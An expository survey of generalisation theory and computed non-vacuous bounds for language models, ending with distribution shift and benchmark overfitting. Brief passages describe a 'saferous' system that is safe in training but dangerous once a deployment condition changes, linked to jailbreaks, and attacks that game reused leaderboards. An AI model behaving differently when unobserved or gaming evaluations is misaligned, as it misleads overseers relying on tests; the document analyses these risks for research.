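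Some recent work asks about most of the networks that fit the data instead of all of them. Suppose we set a network's weights at random and keep the result only if it fits the sample. Suppose also that a share p of all settings is right on every possible input. A setting with a population risk above t fits n examples with probability at most exp(−tn). The chance that the network we keep has a risk above t is therefore at most

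exp(−tn)/p.

Even if p is 10^(−1000), about 46,000 examples are enough for a risk of at most 5% with 99% confidence. Uniform convergence can still fail, because some networks that fit the data may have high risk, but these are a tiny share of the networks that fit.

*Deep lifts* (2026) proves a bound of this form that replaces the perfect settings with a smaller network that fits the data, and allows some of the labels to be arbitrary. In the models studied in *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026), all but an exponentially small fraction of interpolators have nearly the same performance.

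These results explain ordinary training only if the networks SGD finds are much like networks sampled at random from those that fit the training data. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) cites several experiments in which they were.

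## What guarantees have been computed for language models?

A guarantee that gives the same bound for every setting of a large network's weights is vacuous, because there are too many settings. The bounds that researchers have computed for language models instead depend on the length of the model's description, with a shorter description giving a tighter bound on the gap between empirical and true risk.

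### A gap that depends on description length

Suppose that before seeing the data we fix a code that gives each hypothesis h its own string of |h| bits, where no string is the beginning of another. A sequence of fair coin tosses begins with h's string with probability 2^(−|h|). It can begin with at most one of the strings, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 over the whole class, even an infinite one.

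We can therefore use them to divide the failure probability δ, giving h the share δ·2^(−|h|). For a loss in [0, B], Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the population risk of h exceeds its empirical risk by more than ε_h by exp(−2nε_h²/B²). Setting this equal to h's share and solving for ε_h gives h its own limit. By the union bound, some hypothesis breaks its limit with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

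L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + B·√( (|h|·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

This is the description-length bound, or Occam bound. Suppose fine-tuning changes a model by an update that takes 1,000 bits to write down, and we have 10,000 examples. With probability at least 99% (δ = 0.01), the model's error rate on new examples is at most 18.7 percentage points above its training error. A 100-bit update would reduce this limit to 6.1 points, and ten times as much data would have roughly the same effect. With 10,000 examples, the bound becomes vacuous for any update longer than about 28,800 bits.

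Equal shares of δ would give the finite-class theorem, with the same ε for every hypothesis. With unequal shares, ε differs between hypotheses, and the class doesn't need to have uniform convergence. For example, the class of all rules that a computer program can carry out contains the memorisers, so no sample size makes the gap small for every rule in the class. But a program that lists n papayas and their labels takes more than n bits, so the bound on its gap is at least √(ln 2/2), or about 0.59, which is more than its actual gap of 1/2.

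The learner needs to fix only the code before seeing the data, and can then use the same data to choose h and to compute the bound.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester developed in the late 1990s, extends the idea from single hypotheses to distributions over them. The prior P is a distribution that we fix before seeing the data. The posterior Q may depend on the data, and we predict with a hypothesis drawn at random from Q. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

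E_Q[L_D(h)] ≤ E_Q[L_S(h)] + B·√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ),

where KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) when h comes from Q. If Q always picks the same h, this is ln(1/P(h)). With P(h) = 2^(−|h|), we get the description-length bound again, with a slightly larger confidence term.

Spreading Q over many hypotheses tightens the bound when they do equally well. If 2¹⁰⁰ different 1,000-bit updates fit the data equally well, choosing among them uniformly at random reduces the complexity term from 1,000 bits to 900. Most of the results for language models instead concern one fixed model, although the papers often call their bounds PAC-Bayes.

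### Pretrained models

Lotfi and colleagues computed the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models in December 2023. They used the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, and a collection of web pages with more than nine billion tokens. They counted each document as one independent example and bounded the loss by smoothing the model's predictions.

The description of an ordinary GPT-2 is far too long, so Lotfi and colleagues train a model in a compressible form from the start. The weights begin at random values that a short seed can reproduce. Training may change a weight matrix only by adding the product of two thin matrices, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The entries of the thin matrices are fixed random combinations of a much shorter list of numbers, and training adjusts only this list. Finally, the researchers round these numbers to a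 few levels and give the common levels shorter codes.

| | Compressed model | Ordinary GPT-2 | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed loss (bits per token) | 12.12 | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| Loss on held-out text (bits per token) | 10.53 | 4.35 | 15.62 |

The guarantee for the compressed model is only 1.6 bits above its measured loss, so the bound is fairly tight. But the compressed model is 6.2 bits worse than the ordinary one and often produces ungrammatical text. The bound guarantees an error rate of at most 96.4% in predicting the next token, compared with 99.99% for guessing.

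Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) avoided most of this damage by counting tokens instead of documents in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. Tokens in a document depend on each other, but if we subtract from the loss on each token its expected value given the preceding text, the difference has mean zero whatever that text was. Azuma's inequality applies to sums of such differences and gives a bound of the same form, where n is now the number of tokens.

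With 1.2 trillion tokens, a model's description can be long. Rounding the 70 billion weights of Meta's LLaMA2-70B to two bits each gives 140 billion bits, or about one bit for every nine tokens. This requires no special training, and the guarantee is 6.39 bits per token. The 7-billion-weight version has a better guarantee, 4.28 bits per token, because its shorter description lowers the figure by more than its higher training loss raises it.

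The token-level bound guarantees less because it applies only to newly drawn next tokens in contexts that already occur in the sample.

Compute-efficient training usually uses about 20 tokens per weight, so at a fixed precision the description length per token stays the same as models grow. The later paper *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* finds that the bound still improves, because the loss of larger models varies less from token to token and rounding their weights degrades them less.

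In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) shorten the model's description by recording how to train it instead of its final weights. A student model uses a known random seed to propose its own training texts, and a stronger teacher selects among them. The description lists only the selections, which take few bits when the student's predictions are already close to the teacher's. Anyone with this list can repeat the training and recover the student without the teacher.

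For models trained by the efficient recipe, the description uses roughly one bit per weight, and less for larger models. The resulting bounds are tighter than those for four-bit rounding, even if we assume that rounding doesn't worsen the model's performance. They apply only to the student, not the teacher. Finding the selections can also take prohibitively long, so Qiu and colleagues calculate the description's length without producing it.

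### Models trained on automatically checked answers

Many current models learn to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes answers to problems, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives the first non-vacuous bounds computed for billion-parameter models trained this way.

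Here the model's answers are random too. At each step it scores every token and samples the next one with probabilities that depend on the scores. Zhu and colleagues use a known trick to separate this randomness from the model. If we divide the scores by the sampling temperature, add an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each and pick the token with the highest total, each token is chosen with exactly the same probability as before. We can therefore draw all the Gumbel numbers in advance, without knowing the model. The answer is then a fixed function of the problem, these numbers and the hypothesis h, so the usual argument applies.

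Two errors remain, because the sample contains only n problems and the model answers each one only k times. Each error gets half of δ. If Â(h) is the share of correct answers among all nk, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every h has an expected accuracy of at least

Â(h) − (1 + 1/√k)·√( (|h|·ln 2 + 2·ln|h| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

The term 2·ln|h| accounts for the need to state the description's length. Zhu and colleagues use k = 64, so the sampling noise adds only an eighth to the penalty.

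The hypothesis is an update to Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion weights. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA update gives a vacuous bound. But the bound depends on how many bits it takes to describe the final update, not on how much computation went into finding it. Zhu and colleagues therefore first train a teacher by reinforcement learning with a large update. They then train a student with a tiny update on answers it generates itself, using the teacher's feedback on every token. The student has 16 adjustable numbers for each of 249 weight matrices, 3,984 in all, and a fixed procedure expands them into changes to the full matrices. Each number is rounded to one of five levels, so the update can be described in a few thousand bits.

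The last column of the table applies the formula with δ = 0.05. It includes 2.2 points to allow for sampling error, because the training accuracy was estimated from 4,096 of the problems.

| Task | Problems | Length of update (bits) | Accuracy minus bound (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
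| Questions to database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

This agrees with the 6–11% gap that Zhu and colleagues report between the student's accuracy and the bound. The bounds are 9–51% above the base model's accuracy, so the training provably improves accuracy on new problems. The student keeps 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. Training the tiny update directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, gives a bound 15% lower on average.

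The largest improvement is on database queries, where the base model gets only about 5% right. These answers count as correct only if they have the required format, so some of the improvement may come from learning the format.

The certificate covers the average accuracy of the rounded student, as measured by the checking program, on fresh problems from the same source. It doesn't cover the teacher. The proof assumes the base model was fixed before the problems were drawn. The general-knowledge set includes public test collections that are years older than Qwen3.5. If the base model's pretraining data included those problems, the model depends on the sample and the theorem no longer applies. The GPT-2 bounds don't have this weakness, because the compressed model started from random weights.

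### Tiny updates, prompts and surrogates

The description has to be shorter still when there is little data. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) fine-tune models that judge whether another model's response is safe. Their smallest update to a 32-layer judge has one adjustable two-bit number per layer and one 16-bit scale shared by all layers, for a total of 80 bits. Storing a separate scale for each layer would bring the total to 576 bits.

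They also use a bound that is tighter when the error rate is low. If such a judge is wrong on 10% of 792 examples, this bound certifies with 95% confidence that its true error rate is at most about 27%, compared with 30% from the square-root formula. Lamb and colleagues obtain non-vacuous certificates from a real dataset of this size.

A prompt can also serve as the hypothesis. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) search for a prompt that makes a language model recognise hate speech, and use the probability a language model assigns to the prompt's text as the prior. Their best prompt, "Is this hate speech?", takes about 25 bits to encode when the prior is conditioned on the task. Its error is 13.1% on 160 training examples and 11.2% on test data. They report a bound of 46.8% on the true error at 90% confidence, slightly below the 50% error of random guessing.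 The description-length bound would give 38% from the same figures.

Bazinet and colleagues bound the original model's error rate without compressing the model. They train a simpler surrogate that has a good bound, and measure how often the two models disagree on fresh unlabelled data. Whenever the original is wrong, either the surrogate is also wrong or the two disagree, so the original's error rate is at most the surrogate's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. For example, if the surrogate's error rate is certified to be at most 8% and the models disagree on 3% of 10,000 unlabelled examples, the original's error rate is at most 12.5%, including 1.5 points for sampling error. They apply the method to classifiers built on GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a smaller language model.

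### Certifying and explaining

If the aim is only to certify a model, a held-out test set usually gives a tighter guarantee. Holding out 4,096 of the mathematics problems, less than 1% of them, would certify the accuracy of Zhu and colleagues' student to within 1.9 points at 95% confidence. The same margin would apply to the teacher, since it doesn't depend on description length. In the example of the 80-bit judge, which has only 792 examples, holding out 200 gives a margin of 8.7 points instead of about 17, but leaves the judge a quarter less data to learn from. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* acknowledges that applying Hoeffding's inequality to a frozen model would give a tighter bound than its own, but argues that this would reveal nothing about the model's structure.

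The case for description-length bounds is therefore that they help to explain generalisation. They explain why a compressed model has a small gap between empirical and true risk. Few hypotheses have such short descriptions, so it is unlikely that one of them fits the data by luck.

It is much less clear that this explains why ordinary models generalise. On Lamb and colleagues' largest dataset, of about 300,000 examples, ordinary LoRA updates took 0.8 million to 28 million bits to describe and had vacuous certificates. Yet their test error was 2.1 to 6.7 points lower than that of the most compressed updates. Lamb and colleagues find that certificates get tighter as descriptions get shorter, but this largely follows from the formula and is little help in identifying which models predict best.

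Shorter descriptions of the ordinary models may exist that nobody has found. Qiu and colleagues provide some evidence for this, because among models with the same loss, the larger ones have shorter descriptions under their method. When they train a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its description keeps growing and the bound is best after about one pass, so the bound predicts the overfitting that comes with repetition. In the prompt experiment, too, a 120-bit prompt had a lower training error (8.7%) than the 25-bit prompt but a higher test error (14.1%). None of these results explains why training finds models with short descriptions.

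## What does the guarantee leave out even when it holds?

Suppose the tasty papayas on an island form a ring in the plane of colour and softness, and the best rectangle is wrong on 45% of papayas. With enough data, ERM will find a rectangle that is wrong on at most 50%, which satisfies the guarantee with ε = 0.05 but may be no more accurate than tossing a coin.

### Near-best can still be bad

The population risk of the learner's output ĥ has two parts:

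L_D(ĥ) = inf L_D + [L_D(ĥ) − inf L_D].

The risk of the learned hypothesis is the sum of the approximation error, which is the lowest risk in the class, and the excess risk, also called the estimation error. Uniform convergence bounds only the excess risk.

A larger class usually lowers the approximation error and raises the bound on the estimation error. With n = 10,000 examples and constants left out, the bound √(d/n) is 0.02 for a class of VC dimension d = 4 and 0.2 for d = 400. The larger class has the better guarantee only if its best rule has an error rate more than 18 percentage points below that of the smaller class's best rule.

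If even the lowest training error in a class is high, we can tell that the class is bad, but the theory does not help us find a better one. Sterkenburg cites the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who objected in 1999 that such results give "no guidance" on which small class to choose.

### Every small class has equally small rivals

Ebtekar and colleagues turn this objection into a short proof. They add the same fixed function f to every member of a class of real-valued functions. In the definition of Rademacher complexity, this adds the average of σᵢf(xᵢ) to the supremum. That average is the same for every member and has mean zero, so the complexity doesn't change. The counterpart for yes-or-no rules is to flip every rule's answer on some fixed set of inputs. Different labellings stay different after the flip, so the new class shatters the same sets and has the same VC dimension.

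For example, suppose we flip every rectangle's answer on papayas whose softness reading ends in an odd digit. The flipped class also has VC dimension 4. If odd and even endings are equally common among papayas of every kind, then on an island where some rectangle classifies every papaya correctly, every flipped rule is wrong about half the time. The reverse is true on an island where a flipped rule is perfect. Nobody expects the second kind of island, but VC dimension gives no reason to choose rectangles over the flipped rules.

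By the same argument, the complexity of a class of linear predictors depends on the radius of the set of weight vectors, not on where its centre is. A ball of radius 1 around a vector of length 1,000 is as easy to learn from as a ball of radius 1 around zero. So although the bound BR/√n seems to favour short weight vectors, it does not.

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the choice between classes with arithmetic modulo 19, where numbers wrap around after 18. An unknown function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and we want its value at 0. The 361 linear functions include f(x) = x, which fits all three points and predicts 0. Adding x³ − 4x² to each of them gives another 361 functions, one of which also fits the points but predicts 9. The finite-class formula gives the same guarantee for both classes. But if the unknown function is f(x) = x, every function in the second class differs from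 it by a cubic, which has at most three roots, so even the best one is wrong on 16 of the 19 numbers.

Past experience can't settle the choice without a further assumption. Guessing the next problem from earlier ones is itself a learning problem, so the same counting argument applies. If every sequence of problems is equally plausible at the start, every possible next problem remains equally plausible no matter how many have been seen.

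### A universal preference, and what it costs

Ebtekar and colleagues propose to build the preference on Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. It predicts a sequence bit by bit with a weighted mixture of all programs, where a program p of length |p| bits has a weight of about 2^(−|p|). The mixture gives any sequence at least 2^(−|p|) times the probability that p gives it. The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds that of p by at most |p| bits, however long the sequence. For a 1,000-bit program, the excess averages at most 0.001 bits per prediction over a million predictions.

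A program's length depends on the language, so their version lets the programs consult everything the learner already has access to, such as a snapshot of the internet. They call this the learner's "information vantage point". They prove that a rival program can then do much better only if its code already contains information about the data that is missing from the vantage point. Like the guarantee for ERM, this one ensures only that no realistic alternative is much better, so the predictions can still be poor.

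No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, and Ebtekar and colleagues offer it as an ideal for unlimited computation. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, argues that the ideal gives little guidance. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit that the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. A program can generate this sequence, but the predictor incurs a log loss of at least one bit at every step. Every computable approximation therefore lacks the universality that made the ideal attractive. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that different approximations need not converge to the same predictions.

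Sterkenburg also objects that any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of programming language. The vantage point partly answers this objection, because it determines which languages are available. But it doesn't rank the approximations that a real learner could use.

The theorem also covers only the log loss. Under the 0–1 loss, an adversary can make any predictor wrong on every bit, even though either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues leave a version for other losses to future work.

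### Finding the best rule can take too long

Even with a good class, the guarantee of low excess risk assumes that the learner can find a rule with nearly the lowest training error. For halfspaces with clean labels, each example gives a linear inequality on the weights, and linear programming quickly finds weights that satisfy them all. With noisy labels, there may be no halfspace that satisfies every inequality, so the learner has to find one that violates as few as possible.

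The number of examples needed to learn halfspaces agnostically grows only in proportion to the dimension. But Eden, Glinskih and Raskhodnikova (2025) recall in *Fast Agnostic Learners in the Plane* that the problem is NP-hard when the dimension can grow, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast algorithm. They credit this to work from 2009 onwards, which shows that the problem is hard even for weak learners, which need only do slightly better than guessing.

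In the plane the problem is manageable, but running time can still grow much faster than the number of examples needed. Eden and colleagues give an algorithm for learning triangles that needs on the order of 1/ε² examples and 1/ε⁶ steps, while the best earlier algorithm took 1/ε¹⁰ steps. At ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 400 examples and 64 million steps, down from about ten trillion steps. Nobody knows whether the remaining gap between examples and steps is necessary.

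### When the future differs from the sample

Everything so far assumes that new examples come from the same D as the sample. Suppose they come from D′ instead. The total variation distance TV between D and D′ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For a loss in [0, B], the risk of h is the integral, for t from 0 to B, of the probability that the loss exceeds t. Changing the distribution moves each of these probabilities by at most TV, so

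|L_D′(h) − L_D(h)| ≤ B·TV.

Suppose a rule is wrong on 5% of papayas at home, and the newcomer moves to an island where 10% of papayas are a kind that never grows at home and the rest are as before. Then TV is 0.1, and the bound on the new error rate is 15%. The actual rate is 14.5% if the rule is wrong about every papaya of the new kind. The best rule in the class may also change, so the bound on the excess risk rises from ε to ε + 2B·TV. Collecting more papayas at home reduces ε but not TV.

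If some feature is present throughout training and absent afterwards, TV is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example from AI safety, modelled on Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented colour "grue". Let E be any condition that holds throughout training and fails once the system is in use, and let "saferous" mean safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Every training example of a safe response is also an example of a saferous one, so neither the training loss nor a test set from the same source can distinguish a safe system from a saferous one. They suggest that most jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training, work by introducing such a condition.

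A milder case is an image classifier that tells water birds from land birds by the water in the background. Ebtekar and colleagues propose asking whether Solomonoff induction, given the same photographs, would make the same mistake. If it would, a better algorithm won't help, and the learner needs other data or further assumptions.

### An average can hide the failures

Population risk is an average, so even a low risk can mean many failures when a system is used often. A system with a failure rate of 0.001 that people use ten million times will fail about 10,000 times. If the failures are independent, the actual number will probably be within 200 of that.

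To show with 95% confidence that a single fixed system fails less than once in ten million uses on average, we need about 30 million test examples without a mistake.

An average error rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed across groups. A rule that is wrong on 1% of cases may be wrong about everyone in a group that makes up 1% of the population. We can estimate the error rate for each group separately if we name the groups in advance, but a sample of 10,000 contains only about 100 members of such a group. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality then allows the estimated error rate to be off by up to 13.6 percentage points for the group, compared with 1.4 for the population.

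An attacker can choose inputs instead of drawing them from D. Even random draws from D, at a failure rate of 0.001, would turn up an input that makes the system fail after about 1,000 tries on average, and the attacker could then reuse that input.

### Choosing after seeing the scores

A held-out test set seems to avoid the difficulties of uniform convergence, because the models are fixed before anyone looks at the test data. With 10,000 test items, Hoeffding's inequality puts one model's score within 0.014 of its true value at 95% confidence. For 100 models fixed in advance, the finite-class formula puts every score within 0.020, so the bound still holds for whichever model scores best.

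The calculation fails if earlier scores influence later models. Suppose the labels are "yes" or "no", and someone submits models that guess at random. By luck, each scores a little above or below 50%. They then reverse the answers of those that scored below 50% and submit the majority vote of all the models. Each model now agrees with the test labels slightly more often than not, and the vote combines these slight advantages into a larger one.

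| Random guessers | Margin if all models were fixed in advance | Typical test accuracy of the vote | True accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 78.8% | 50% |

The vote isn't one of the models counted in the formula. With 100 guessers, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to choose which to reverse, and the vote could have used any of them. A union bound over all the resulting rules gives a margin of 6.0 points, which does cover the vote. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies similar counting to AI agents that modify themselves and keep a change if it passes a test on a reused benchmark. Its method divides the failure probability among all possible histories of accepted and rejected changes.

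Better ways of answering adaptive questions reduce the test set size required, but not to the level for fixed models. Allouah and Duchi (2026) explain in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that accurate answers to k adaptive questions require a test set of order √k in the worst case, compared with log k for questions fixed in advance. Increasing k from 100 to 10,000 multiplies √k by ten but only doubles log k.

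Real benchmarks have held up better than this worst case. When researchers built new test sets for two image benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. But *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) attributes the drop largely to a change in the distribution of images, and reports that the models kept their ranking. Allouah and Duchi also cite a study of more than a hundred Kaggle contests that found little severe overfitting to the leaderboard.

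Fregonara and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they trained 30 versions of a model with random settings, such as the learning rate, and compared the version that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set inflated scores on every benchmark, but usually by less than other sources of noise, and rankings barely changed if every model got the same treatment. This is only weak evidence about adaptive reuse, because they drew the settings without looking at any test scores, so the finite-class formula already covers a choice among the 30 models.

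One explanation for the good record is that developers learn little from each score. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed a leaderboard, the Ladder, that reports a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. At a fixed accuracy, the Ladder needs a test set of the same order of size as models chosen in advance would need. Researchers who respond mainly to clear improvements behave much as if they were using it. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) discusses another explanation, from Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang. If a short message can describe a model to an expert who knows the field but has seen nothing learned from the test set, then the developers were effectively choosing among few models. This is the description-length argument again, with the expert's knowledge as part of the code.

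Allouah and Duchi show that the Ladder's protection weakens when a benchmark has several criteria. Many more submissions can then be the best under some weighting of the criteria, and each one reveals something about the test set. The test set size needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, and reaches order √k once that number is of order log k.

Allouah and Duchi also simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. The attacker submitted random rules that sent each question to one of two models, then combined the rules by majority vote. The benchmark revealed a submission's scores on the separate tasks only if no earlier submission was at least as good on all of them. In 95% of trials, on average, the attacker came first on the reused test items but not on held-out ones. When the benchmark revealed only new records in the overall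 score, this happened in 49% of trials. The attacks used thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

Test items can also leak into the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, before any fine-tuning, can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. A model's score on such items partly reflects its performance on training data, so even a single evaluation of a single model can mislead.
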